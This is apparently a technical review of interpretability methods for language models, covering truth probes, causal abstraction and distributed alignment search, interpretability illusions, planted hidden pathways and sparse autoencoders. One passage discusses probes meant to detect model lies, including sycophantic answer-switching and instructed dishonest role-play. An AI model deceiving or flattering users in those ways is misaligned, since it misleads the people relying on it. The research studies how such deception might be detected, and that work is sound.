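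The proposed yardsticks also disagree. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that did well on random part-of-speech tags, with 74.48% accuracy, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, while another test in the same paper indicated the opposite. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) finds that the measures of Hewitt and Liang and of Pimentel and colleagues have similar errors, which are small when the probe fits the real task and its control about equally well. *Conditional probing* (2021) makes the family of allowed probes part of the definition of what is being measured. This is honest, but somebody still has to choose the family. (Alignment maps in causal abstraction involve the same trade-off.)

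Sometimes a probe has to be complex because the labels were badly chosen. In 2022 researchers trained a small network on the moves of the board game Othello and probed it for whether each square was black, white or empty. Garg (2026) reports in *How High Is 0.6?* that the linear probe reached 74% accuracy. That is less than the 80% one can get from knowing who placed each disc, without working out which discs have been flipped since. A non-linear probe did better. In 2023 other researchers changed the labels to "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the viewpoint of the player to move, and a linear probe reached 99%. To get a disc's colour from these labels, one has to combine "mine or theirs" with whose turn it is, which is another XOR. The non-linear probe had been translating the network's format into the original labels.

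Researchers still use control tasks, and now adapt them to the shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether patching with an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Because activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, a probe could do well from position alone. The control shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, and all 50 probes at the main layers beat it, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for another.

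### What else the labels pick out

Garg proposes comparing every probe with a *floor*, the score one can get from simple features of the input alone. If the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows, the useful number is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

One published set of probes read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations with 94 to 98% accuracy. A classifier that only counted short sequences of words or characters in the conversation reached 92 to 98%. The conversations were role-played, and their writers had been told to reveal the attribute. The probes would therefore be expected to score highly whether or not the model represents its users, so their accuracy doesn't count for or against the hypothesis that it does.

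Truth is a harder label to separate from the properties that correlate with it. To train a truth probe, researchers need statements whose truth nobody disputes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that on such a dataset, "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online" and "accepted by the scientific community", so the probe could have learned any of the three. One early set of truth probes scored over 80% on common facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negations.

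Later results show that this failure is less general than it seemed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) hypothesizes that success on negations depends more on the language model than on the probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that the layer matters too. Probes trained on simple affirmative statements were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. They systematically labeled true negated statements false and false ones true, as expected if they were detecting that "Paris" and "France" belong together, regardless of the "not". In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement.

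Garg's floors give more support to truth probes. On two datasets of number comparisons, the wording alone gave 97 to 99% accuracy, so doing well there shows very little about a probe. But a text classifier trained on those comparisons got only 49% when tested on whether Spanish–English translations were correct, while the published probes got 97%, which is 94% of the distance from that floor to a perfect score. The probes had therefore learned something other than the wording of number comparisons.

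A probe that perfectly separates true statements from false ones may still not detect what the model believes, because its training labels record what is true, and nobody has labels for the model's beliefs. Researchers therefore use statements that the model surely gets right, much as someone learning an unknown language has to assume that its speakers are right about whether it is raining. This is a reasonable way to start, but if we identify the model's beliefs by their agreement with the truth, we can't then use that agreement as evidence that its beliefs are accurate.

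### Conditions for calling something a representation or a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein summarise three conditions that the philosopher Harding proposed in 2023 for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. In the two-bit network, h₂ carries information about b, but the network does not use that information to perform its task, so h₂ fails the second condition. The third condition is the most disputed. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant for beliefs, since anything that marks claims as true or false could mark them wrongly, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) also leaves it out.

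Herrmann and Levinstein set four requirements for a state to count as a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree. *Accuracy* means the state is mostly right on questions the model ought to get right. *Coherence* means it respects logic and does not change when someone rephrases a sentence. *Uniformity* means the same method of reading it works on every subject, including cities and numbers. *Use* means the model's output depends on it. Accuracy and coherence together are not enough, because a state that tracks whether the scientific community accepts a claim, rather than whether the claim is true, could meet both reasonably well.

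Use is the hardest requirement to test. If we pushed a model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", and it then recommended taking a newspaper out into the rain, this would be evidence that the model had been using the representation as a belief. But true beliefs are as helpful for deceiving people as for informing them, so the effect researchers should look for depends on what the model is doing, which they usually do not know.

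Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants interpretability to identify propositional attitudes as well as concepts. We can find the concepts "kill" and "humans" in a model's activations without knowing whether the proposition is "kill humans" or "don't kill humans", and we can find the proposition without knowing whether it is a goal, a belief or a mere supposition. Chalmers would like a log of all these attitudes as they occur, and thinks that probes are a long way from providing one. A standard probe covers one proposition chosen in advance, requires researchers to know when that proposition is true, and has no obvious counterpart for goals. Chalmers also notes that probes rely on information and that interventions are needed to test use, whereas many philosophical theories of mental content appeal to both.

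### Do truth probes carry over to new settings?

Researchers can test uniformity more directly than the other requirements, by training a probe on one kind of statement and testing it on another. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truth probes generally fail on new tasks, although probes trained on one set of factual questions work on other sets.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports better transfer in Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, ethical, and truth within a fictional story) worked well on the other four, but they did hardly better than chance on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

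In one of these, the model answered a science question, then switched after a user with relevant expertise preferred a different answer. Ying and colleagues count this as a sycophantic lie. But a model that defers to someone with a PhD in mathematics may have changed its estimate of the answer, in which case a good lie detector should not flag it. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a *true* statement counted as the lie because it went against what the user expected. Probes trained on these labels had an AUROC of 0.28 on ordinary truth. Swapping the labels so that false statements count as lies changes this to 0.72. The failures are still a practical problem for detecting these behaviours, but how much they reveal about the model's concept of truth depends on whether one accepts the labels.

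Ying and colleagues also asked whether the angle between two probe directions predicts transfer. The ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation. A version weighted by the covariance Σ of the activations in the test data,

w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B),

explained 98%. This is a good reason to distrust claims that two truth directions are unrelated because they are at right angles in the raw activation space. As an explanation of transfer, though, the 98% is less impressive than it looks. The weighted cosine is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If probe B is nearly perfect on that data, any probe whose scores closely match B's has to do well there too.

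A single probe trained on all the kinds of statement did well on all of them, including both kinds of lying. Ying and colleagues conclude that general truth directions exist and that training on one domain may fail to find them. But such a probe could also succeed by adding up several narrow directions. They found five general directions at right angles to each other, which makes one lucky combination a less likely explanation. After removing four of them, they could still find directions that worked for one domain and were nearly useless for the others.

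Steering the model along a domain-specific direction made it more confident in correct answers relative to incorrect ones, while steering along the general direction made its performance slightly worse. So the direction that works best as a general truth detector may be one the model makes little use of when it answers.

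## Causal abstraction: matching a network to an algorithm

Elazar and colleagues deleted a property from a model's activations to test whether the model needed it. *Causal abstraction* is a more demanding test. A researcher proposes an algorithm that the network might be running, changes one of the algorithm's variables, and makes the corresponding change inside the network. The researcher then checks whether the algorithm and the network still give the same output. If their outputs match under all such changes, the researcher concludes that the network implements the algorithm.

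A network that merely contains some information should fail the test, because it must also behave as predicted when researchers change its internal state. But a mapping determines which change in the network corresponds to a change in the algorithm, and researchers usually find that mapping by training it to pass the test.

### What it takes to implement an algorithm

Psychologists sometimes show a child or an animal two pairs of objects and ask whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm for this *hierarchical equality* task has two intermediate variables. B₁ records whether the first two objects match, B₂ records whether the last two match, and the answer is yes if B₁ = B₂.

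Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define when a network implements such an algorithm. Let τ translate states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. Then for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(state of the network after i) = state of the algorithm after ω(i).

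In the simplest case, each variable has its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand in which two units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁). Both are zero if x₁ and x₂ are equal, and one is positive if they differ, so together they can represent B₁.

Trained networks are rarely this tidy, and a variable may be spread over many neurons that also have other functions. Researchers therefore recode a layer with an invertible function φ, the *alignment map*, and look for the variables among the new coordinates. Because φ is invertible, they can change the coordinates, convert them back into activations, and run the rest of the network. In one network trained on hierarchical equality, researchers found no suitable groups of neurons, but they did find the algorithm after rotating the activations. Giving each variable its own block of coordinates matters because,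 as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes, agreement under interventions does not by itself establish where the network represents each variable.

The usual change is an interchange intervention, or patching. Suppose the objects match in both pairs of one input, the base, so the answer is yes. In a second input, the donor, the objects in the first pair differ. If we run the algorithm on the base but copy in B₁ from the donor, the answer becomes no. Copying the coordinates that stand for B₁ from the donor run into the base run should also change the network's answer to no. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) states the usual interpretation, that a high IIA means the network faithfully implements the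 hypothesized algorithm.

### Distributed alignment search

Nobody could find a good rotation of thousands of coordinates by hand. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns one:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of coordinates for each variable. Start with an untrained φ.
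2. Draw a base input and a donor input.
3. Run the algorithm on the base, with one variable set to its value on the donor. The output, y, is the target.
4. Run the network on both inputs up to the chosen layer and apply φ to both activation vectors. Replace the base's coordinates for the variable with the donor's, apply φ⁻¹, and let the network finish.
5. Adjust φ, leaving the network as it is, so that the network gives y a higher probability. Repeat from step 2.
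6. Measure IIA on new pairs of inputs.

If the matrix S selects the variable's coordinates, step 4 produces the activation

h′ = φ⁻¹(S φ(h_donor) + (I − S) φ(h_base)),

and step 5 minimises −Σ log p(y | h′) over the training pairs.

The algorithm under test supplies the training targets in step 3, so the search optimizes φ to make the network behave as the hypothesis predicts. The score depends only on the final output. Training on these targets does not by itself make the test circular, because a rotation has limited freedom and may not produce the predicted behavior. Fixing the number of coordinates in advance limits the search further, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes this limit by learning that number too.

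The first DAS experiments found perfect alignments for two relations, equality between objects and entailment between words. The representation of entailment could be broken down into representations of the individual words, but the representation of equality could not be broken down in this way. A layer can therefore get a perfect score for a relation even if it stores only the items being related.

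### An algorithm the two-bit network does not run

The two-bit network outputs h₁ = a and ignores h₂ = b, so it never compares the bits. An algorithm that does compare them could compute X = a XOR b and then output X XOR b, which equals a because the second XOR undoes the first. This algorithm gives the same output as the network on all four inputs.

The alignment map in this example is φ(a, b) = (a XOR b, b). It sends the four hidden states to four different points, and its inverse is φ⁻¹(x, b) = (x XOR b, b). It can leave every other point of the plane unchanged. The base is (0, 1) and the donor is (0, 0), and the network outputs 0 on both.

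| | Hidden layer | After applying φ |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Donor | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Base with the donor's first coordinate | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |

The new hidden state is (1, 1), so the output flips to 1. The algorithm also outputs 1, because X is 0 on the donor, b is 1 on the base, and 0 XOR 1 = 1. For any base (a, b) and donor (a′, b′), the network and the algorithm both output a′ XOR b′ XOR b, so they match on all 16 pairs and the IIA is 100%. But φ, not the network, compares the two inputs, and φ⁻¹ then undoes the comparison.

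No linear map can achieve this. If φ is linear, swapping coordinates gives h′ = h_base + P(h_donor − h_base) for some fixed matrix P. When the base and the donor differ only in b, h₁ changes by p(b′ − b), where p is a fixed number. In the example above, b′ − b = −1 and the output has to rise from 0 to 1, so p must be negative. If we exchange the base and the donor, the output again has to rise from 0 to 1, but now b′ − b = 1, so p must be positive. If any output above one half counts as 1, a linear map can match at most 12 of the 16 pairs, as φ(a, b) = (a + b, b) does.

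### Any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that large networks have the same problem. With no limits on φ, every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, as long as the interventions only use values that arise from real inputs. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
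- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that produces it.
- The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues also prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1, even though that assumption may look like the strongest. The third assumption can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their outputs.

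The proof relies on the fact that only countably many activation vectors ever occur at a layer, while a single coordinate can take uncountably many values. φ can therefore recode the vectors so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole vector. Any variable of the algorithm can then be computed from any coordinate.

Now suppose swapping one coordinate produces a mixture that never occurs in an ordinary run. The mixture's coordinates still determine what the algorithm would output. The proof can define φ⁻¹ to send this mixture to any unused activation vector that makes the network give that output. Such a vector is always available, because uncountably many vectors produce each output and only countably many are already used. Doing this layer by layer gives an IIA of 100%.

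In effect, φ is a lookup table containing the algorithm's output for every intervention. The network only has to keep its inputs distinct and be able to produce each output. The theorem does not show that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, or that a learned map would work on new inputs.

### Alignments with random networks

Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn some. They trained a network with three layers of 16 units on hierarchical equality, where each object was a list of four numbers, and it reached over 99% accuracy. They tested three algorithms on it. One computes B₁ and B₂ separately, one has only B₁ as an intermediate variable, and one copies the first object and works out the answer directly from there.

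They tried three increasingly flexible kinds of map for φ. With an identity map, they looked for variables in the neurons themselves. With a linear map, they could rotate the layer first. The third was a *reversible network*, a neural network in which every layer can be undone exactly.

The identity map generally did worst. With linear maps, IIA for the first two algorithms was much lower at the third layer than at the earlier ones, which looks like evidence about where the network stores these variables. With the reversible network, IIA was nearly perfect at every layer, so this difference between layers disappeared. The most flexible map reached over 80% for the first algorithm even on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%. A random network has learned nothing about equality, so most of this score must come from φ.

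The second task used language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". This is called indirect object identification. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the person giving is the first or the second one named, and it then outputs the other name. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models, a family of open language models with between 31 and 410 million parameters in this experiment. Only the two larger ones learn the task. With a reversible network as φ, IIA was perfect for randomly initialised models of every size. (When they repeated the experiment with other random seeds of the largest model, they failed to find an alignment for one of five seeds, perhaps because they had not tuned the training.)

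The largest model begins to learn the task around training step 3,000. With an eight-layer reversible network as the map, IIA was nearly perfect at every stage of training, including before the first step. Simpler maps needed a better-trained model, and linear maps followed the model's own accuracy most closely. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify this intuition. They call the problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. A linear map may miss variables that the network encodes in another way, but once non-linear maps are allowed, there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a higher IIA. Researchers had the same dispute about probes and never resolved it.

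The exception was the algorithm that copies the first object. Its IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. With the reversible network, IIA stayed below 55% even on the 1.28 million training examples, but when the network was trained on only 1,000 examples, IIA on those examples exceeded 99%. So the network probably lacked the capacity to build a large enough lookup table.

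The task was also hard because the trained network had nearly discarded the information that the third algorithm needs. All 1.28 million inputs that Sutter and colleagues checked had different activations, so the first object's identity was still present in principle. But at the third layer, the closest activations for inputs with the same values of B₁ and B₂ were only about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs with different values. In practice, then, even a flexible map can fail partly because of the network and partly because of the map's size.

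### Putnam's argument and Chalmers's reply

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a version of this problem when he argued that any physical system implements any computation. Suppose a computer goes through the states A, B, A. A rock warming in the sun also goes through three physical states, p₁, p₂ and p₃. If we define "A" as "p₁ or p₃" and "B" as "p₂", the rock has gone through A, B, A as well.

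David Chalmers replied in 1996 that this is too weak a condition for implementation. The rock matches one sequence of states, whereas a computer would also have gone through the correct states from a different starting state. Chalmers also required a computation's states to have several components, each realised by its own part of the physical system, with the right causal relations between the parts, and the rock has no part that plays the role of a particular variable.

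Causal abstraction imposes similar conditions, because it assigns each variable its own coordinates and tests the effects of changing them. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument. Chalmers's conditions don't block it, because φ can define the parts. In the two-bit network, the part that holds X is a coordinate that exists only after recoding. The theorem is narrower than Putnam's claim in that it applies only to networks that already solve the task, but the random Pythia models show that learned maps can also succeed on networks that don't.

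### Restricting the map

An obvious remedy is to allow only linear maps. This rules out the XOR map, and one of Sutter and colleagues' experiments suggests that it helps in larger networks too. They used two algorithms that always give the same answer:

(P and Q) or (Q and R)
Q and (P or R)

They trained one network to use the first algorithm, with the values of its intermediate variables stored in known places at the second layer. With linear maps, IIA was 100% for that algorithm and about 75% for the second. For a network trained to use the second algorithm, IIA was 100% for the second and about 65% for the first. When a reversible network replaced the linear maps, both algorithms scored almost perfectly on both trained networks.

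Linear maps were therefore enough to distinguish the algorithms when the network stored the variables in a form that a linear map could recover. But a false algorithm still scored 65 to 75%, so an imperfect IIA is weak evidence for an algorithm until it is compared with the scores of rival algorithms.

The restriction assumes the linear representation hypothesis, at least for the variables in question, so a high IIA cannot show that networks encode everything linearly. A low IIA may mean that the network does not implement the algorithm, or that it encodes the algorithm's variables non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length. A rotation could not separate identity from position. As of 2025, however, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained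 large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, which is some support for starting with linear maps.

### Testing the map on new inputs

Another remedy is to test whether φ still works on inputs unlike those used in training. In the main experiments on indirect object identification, the training and test data used the same names but had no sentences in common. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could no longer find an alignment with the randomly initialised 410-million-parameter model. For the trained model, the reversible network still gave a perfect IIA, and a linear map gave a reasonably high one. This is the clearest separation they found between a network that had learned the task and one that had not. However, the result comes from one task and one model size, and the test depends on knowing which change of inputs to try.

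Geiger and colleagues defend causal abstraction by appealing to generalisation. They accept that with unrestricted maps, every network implements every algorithm for its task. They still think that allowing such maps gives a reasonable definition of implementation, because for every change to the algorithm, the map provides a change to the network with the predicted effect. But they deny that every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. People usually want to use an explanation to predict what a system will do on new inputs or after more training.

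Suppose a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces. If the child represents whether two things are the same, we would expect the child to solve it with arrows too. A variable that works only for the original pictures would not support that prediction. Geiger and colleagues cite experiments by Huang and others as evidence that such predictions can work for language models. In those experiments, variables found with linear maps helped to predict how a model would behave on variations of a task.

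They also argue that the maps are hard to learn, saying that even reversible networks failed to learn them. Those networks did fail for the algorithm that copies the first object, but the same kind of map succeeded with the other two algorithms and with random language models. The stronger part of their defence is the distinction between implementing and explaining. In the two-bit network, someone who took the XOR algorithm at face value, without φ, would expect breaking h₂ to damage the output, because the algorithm needs b to undo the first XOR. In fact, the output would not change. Someone who had φ could still use the algorithm to control the network perfectly.

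Even with this defence, the main point holds for hypothesis testing. If an unrestricted map always exists, its existence is no evidence for one algorithm over another, so all the evidence has to come from the restrictions on the map and the tests on new inputs.

Tests on new inputs do not catch every bad map either. If the two-bit network had a hundred further input bits, which it copied into the hidden layer and otherwise ignored, someone could learn the XOR map from a small fraction of the possible inputs. The map would work on all the rest because XOR is a simple rule. Such tests are good at exposing lookup tables, but they can miss a map that itself carries out the algorithm using a rule that generalises.

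Errors raise a related difficulty. Suppose a trained network handles hierarchical equality correctly except for one pair of different objects, which it treats as equal. We might say that it misrepresents that pair. But an algorithm with the mistake built in would fit the network perfectly, and under that algorithm there is no misrepresentation. Geiger and colleagues suggest that we sometimes have reason to prefer the simpler algorithm with the slightly worse fit, for instance because it predicts better, but a researcher who simply maximises IIA would choose the algorithm with the mistake built in.

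### Linear maps that connect unrelated directions

Even linear maps can pass the test for the wrong reason. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described an "interpretability illusion" that can occur when researchers patch only part of an activation vector. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, d and s. Coordinate d is −1 for singular nouns and +1 for plural ones, but no later layer uses it. Coordinate s affects the output but is 0 on every ordinary input.

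If the base is singular, (−1, 0), and the donor is plural, (1, 0), swapping their components along the diagonal between the two axes turns the base into (0, 1). Because s has risen from 0 to 1, the output may change to the plural verb, as if the network used d to decide. Swapping only s changes nothing, because s is 0 in both inputs. When Makelov and colleagues ran this check in their examples, patching only the component that later layers read removed the effect, which they considered a convincing reason to distrust the subspace as an explanation.

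Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answered that such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating interventions, and that whether they count as illusions depends on one's definition of causality. They did not think it a problem in itself for an intervention to involve directions that later layers ignore. This seems right but incomplete. If "causal" means that changing something changes the output in the predicted way, the diagonal is causal. But the network still would not use the diagonal to choose verbs on ordinary inputs, and researchers normally want to know whether it does.

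In the example, s never varies in ordinary runs, but Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that the second direction can be one the model uses all the time. They imagine adding a neuron to an English language model that records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine. The neuron has no connections to later layers, so the model's behaviour stays the same. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can join the neuron to this direction, so that swapping "man" for "woman" along the joint direction changes "is" to "are". It would then look as though gender determined whether the model's verbs were singular or plural.

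The two-bit network has a simple version of this problem. Under the linear map (a + b, b), replacing the base's first coordinate, a + b, with the donor's changes the output from 0 to 1 when the base is (0, 0) and the donor is (0, 1), although b never affects the output in an ordinary run.

*Parasite Features* reports that DAS found such connections in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. The maps were linear and only slightly more flexible than rotations. A linear φ therefore cannot compute XOR, but it can still carry information between places that the network does not connect.

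### Activations outside their normal range

A swap can also create a combination of values that the network would never produce by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions often do this. Some of the resulting changes are harmless because they don't affect what later layers compute. The paper calls others pernicious because they activate hidden pathways that play no part in ordinary runs. The researchers also modified the training objective to keep altered activations closer to natural ones, which makes pernicious changes less likely.

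In a real model, nobody knows which interventions succeed through a hidden pathway. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, therefore planted such pathways in four language models with between 124 million and about 7 billion parameters. Each pathway was inactive on all their test prompts, so the models' answers did not change, but it could become active when an intervention pushed later activations beyond their usual values. Switching the pathways off showed exactly which successes depended on them.

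DAS relied heavily on the planted pathways. When the model had to choose between "he" and "she", the most easily detected planted pathways supplied more than half of the margin behind 81 to 100% of DAS's successes. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that really carried gender, it still produced successes, mostly through the planted pathways. In GPT-2, when DAS could use any direction, a penalty for unnatural activations in later layers cut the share of successes that relied on the planted pathways from nearly all to under 5%. The penalty did not eliminate the false successes when DAS was barred from the real gender directions.

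Two common measures of how unusual an altered activation is did worse than chance at picking out successes that depended on the planted pathways, with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task. The altered activations in these successes were, if anything, closer to natural ones than those in genuine successes. Liu and Chen did better by forcing each unit in later layers to stay within its range in ordinary runs with the same output, then measuring how much of the model's preference disappeared. This gave an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual units out of range. When every unit stayed in range and only their combination was unnatural, the AUROC dropped to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models.

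This matters for studies that offer small distances between altered and original activations as reassurance. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) checked its interventions on Google's Gemma 3 model and found cosine similarities above 0.99 between the two. But natural activations at the same positions are almost as similar to each other, so the measure would miss many differences. Patching one token position recovered 24.3% of the change in the model's stated confidence, while patching the next position recovered none, although both patches were equally close to the original activations. This is better evidence because general disruption would not explain the difference, though a hidden pathway still might.

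How often this happens in unmodified models is uncertain. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on later units being out of range. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for subject–verb agreement when Liu and Chen patched the final token and prevented DAS from using the main directions. These figures exclude pathways that keep every unit in range, which their method cannot reliably detect.

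The XOR map in the two-bit network would pass all of these checks. Each of the 16 swaps produces (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) or (1, 1), which are the hidden states of ordinary runs, and the network's later computation is normal too.

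## Sparse autoencoders: features found under an assumed format

To use a probe or an alignment map, a researcher must first choose a concept or an algorithm. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the researcher instead trains on activations without labels, gets a dictionary of thousands or millions of features, and only then interprets them. A particular hypothesis, such as that a model plans its rhymes, is therefore unlikely to influence the mapping at this stage. But an SAE assumes a format for features, so every feature it finds has that format.

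### More concepts than dimensions

Researchers first hoped that each neuron, a single unit in an MLP layer, would stand for one concept. But many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, a property called *polysemanticity*. The usual explanation has been *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

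Suppose a layer has two dimensions and the network uses them for three concepts, with the directions

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

If only concept 1 is present, h = (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A later layer that ignores negative numbers will detect only concept 1. If concepts 1 and 2 are both present, h = (0.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both signals are half as strong. If all three are present, they cancel out and h = (0, 0), the same as when none is present. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts occur together. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for many more directions than dimensions, with only slight overlaps between them.

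### How an SAE builds its dictionary

An SAE consists of an encoder, which computes a list of feature strengths z from an activation h, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild h from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is the strength of one feature, and the corresponding column of W_dec is that feature's direction, with its length fixed at one. In the basic version, training minimises the average over many activations of

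‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding h. The second penalises active features, and λ sets how heavily.

Suppose a network represents a blue square by adding 3 units of "blue" along (1, 0) and 4 units of "square" along (0, 1), so h = (3, 4), and let λ be 0.1. A dictionary with those two directions rebuilds h exactly with strengths 3 and 4, for a loss of 0.7. A dictionary with the single direction (0.6, 0.8) also rebuilds h exactly, with a strength of 5 and a loss of 0.5. The loss is lower with a single "blue square" feature, although the network built the activation from two parts.

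Suppose another blue square has the activation (4, 3). The two separate directions still give a loss of 0.7, but the single direction can no longer reconstruct h exactly, so its loss is at least 2.4. Which dictionary has the lower loss therefore depends on how much the proportions of blue and square vary in the data, as well as on how the network combines them.

Anyone who trains an SAE assumes before seeing any data that concepts are directions, that their contributions add up, and that only a few are active at once. The researcher also chooses the size of the dictionary. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts the assumption that concepts are directions with an alternative in which they are points, and an activation is a blend of nearby points. In some language models, the days of the week lie on a circle. Points placed around the circle could capture its shape,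 whereas two directions would only identify the plane that contains it.

Good reconstruction is weak evidence for these assumptions, because a large enough dictionary can reconstruct almost any set of activations, however the network works. For example, an SAE with one feature for every training activation could reconstruct each activation perfectly using a single feature.

### Each design has its own blind spots

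In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) identified the assumptions behind common SAE designs by examining which activations can turn a feature on. In a ReLU SAE, a feature is on when w·h + b > 0, so the activation h must lie on one side of a flat boundary. The same is true of JumpReLU SAEs, which add a learned threshold. Such a feature can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary can separate that concept from all the others. If three concepts lie along a line at positions 1, 2 and 3, no ReLU feature can isolate the middle one. The value of w·h + b at 2 is the average of its values at 1 and 3, so if it is positive at 2, it must also be positive at 1 or 3.

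TopK SAEs keep the k strongest features on every input and set the rest to zero. Hindupur and colleagues show that this design assumes concepts differ in angle and all occupy the same number of dimensions.

They checked this on artificial clusters of points. ReLU and JumpReLU features identified a concept perfectly (an F1 score of 1) when a straight line could separate it from the rest, but scored no more than 0.5 when it could not. In another test, five concepts occupied between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK SAEs explained 80% of a concept's variance only when k was larger than the concept's number of dimensions. The researchers also built SpaDE, which activates features according to the input's distance from learned landmarks and lets the number of active features vary. It scored 1 on both concepts in the first test. On activations from a small transformer and an image model, SpaDE's best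 features also matched parts of speech and image classes more closely than the other designs' best features did.

The researchers chose the artificial data to violate the older designs' assumptions, and built SpaDE to handle it. The results on this data confirm their analysis but don't show how often real concepts are arranged this way. The tests on real activations are more informative, though they use human categories that the networks may not rely on. Hindupur and colleagues also acknowledge that SpaDE itself assumes that distance separates concepts. At the least, an SAE's failure to find a concept is weak evidence that the network lacks it, because another design might have found it.

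### Features in networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of the random versions were the models from before training. In others, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. As a control, they fed a trained model a new random vector for every token, even when the same token appeared again.

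Another language model then described each feature and used the description to predict which tokens would activate it. In the larger models, the predictions were about as accurate for random networks as for trained ones, while those for the control were close to chance. In the smallest models, the trained networks had a clearer advantage.

A network with random weights has learned no concepts, so features with good descriptions are not evidence that a network has learned concepts. The structure may come from the text. Any given word is absent from most sentences, so the input is already sparse. Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may largely preserve this sparsity.

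However, in the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they were more abstract. Features in the random models tended to respond to one token or a few at every depth. So SAEs do pick up something that training produced, but the description scores do not measure it. Heap and colleagues add that other researchers, working with chess games, found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones.

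### SAEs with random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs find the right features when the assumed format is correct. They created artificial activations in 100 dimensions, each the sum of about 20 out of 3,200 random directions, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK SAE found 99.9% of them. Three other designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions. One of these designs, BatchTopK, limits the number of active features across a whole batch of inputs rather than for each input, and it found only 3.

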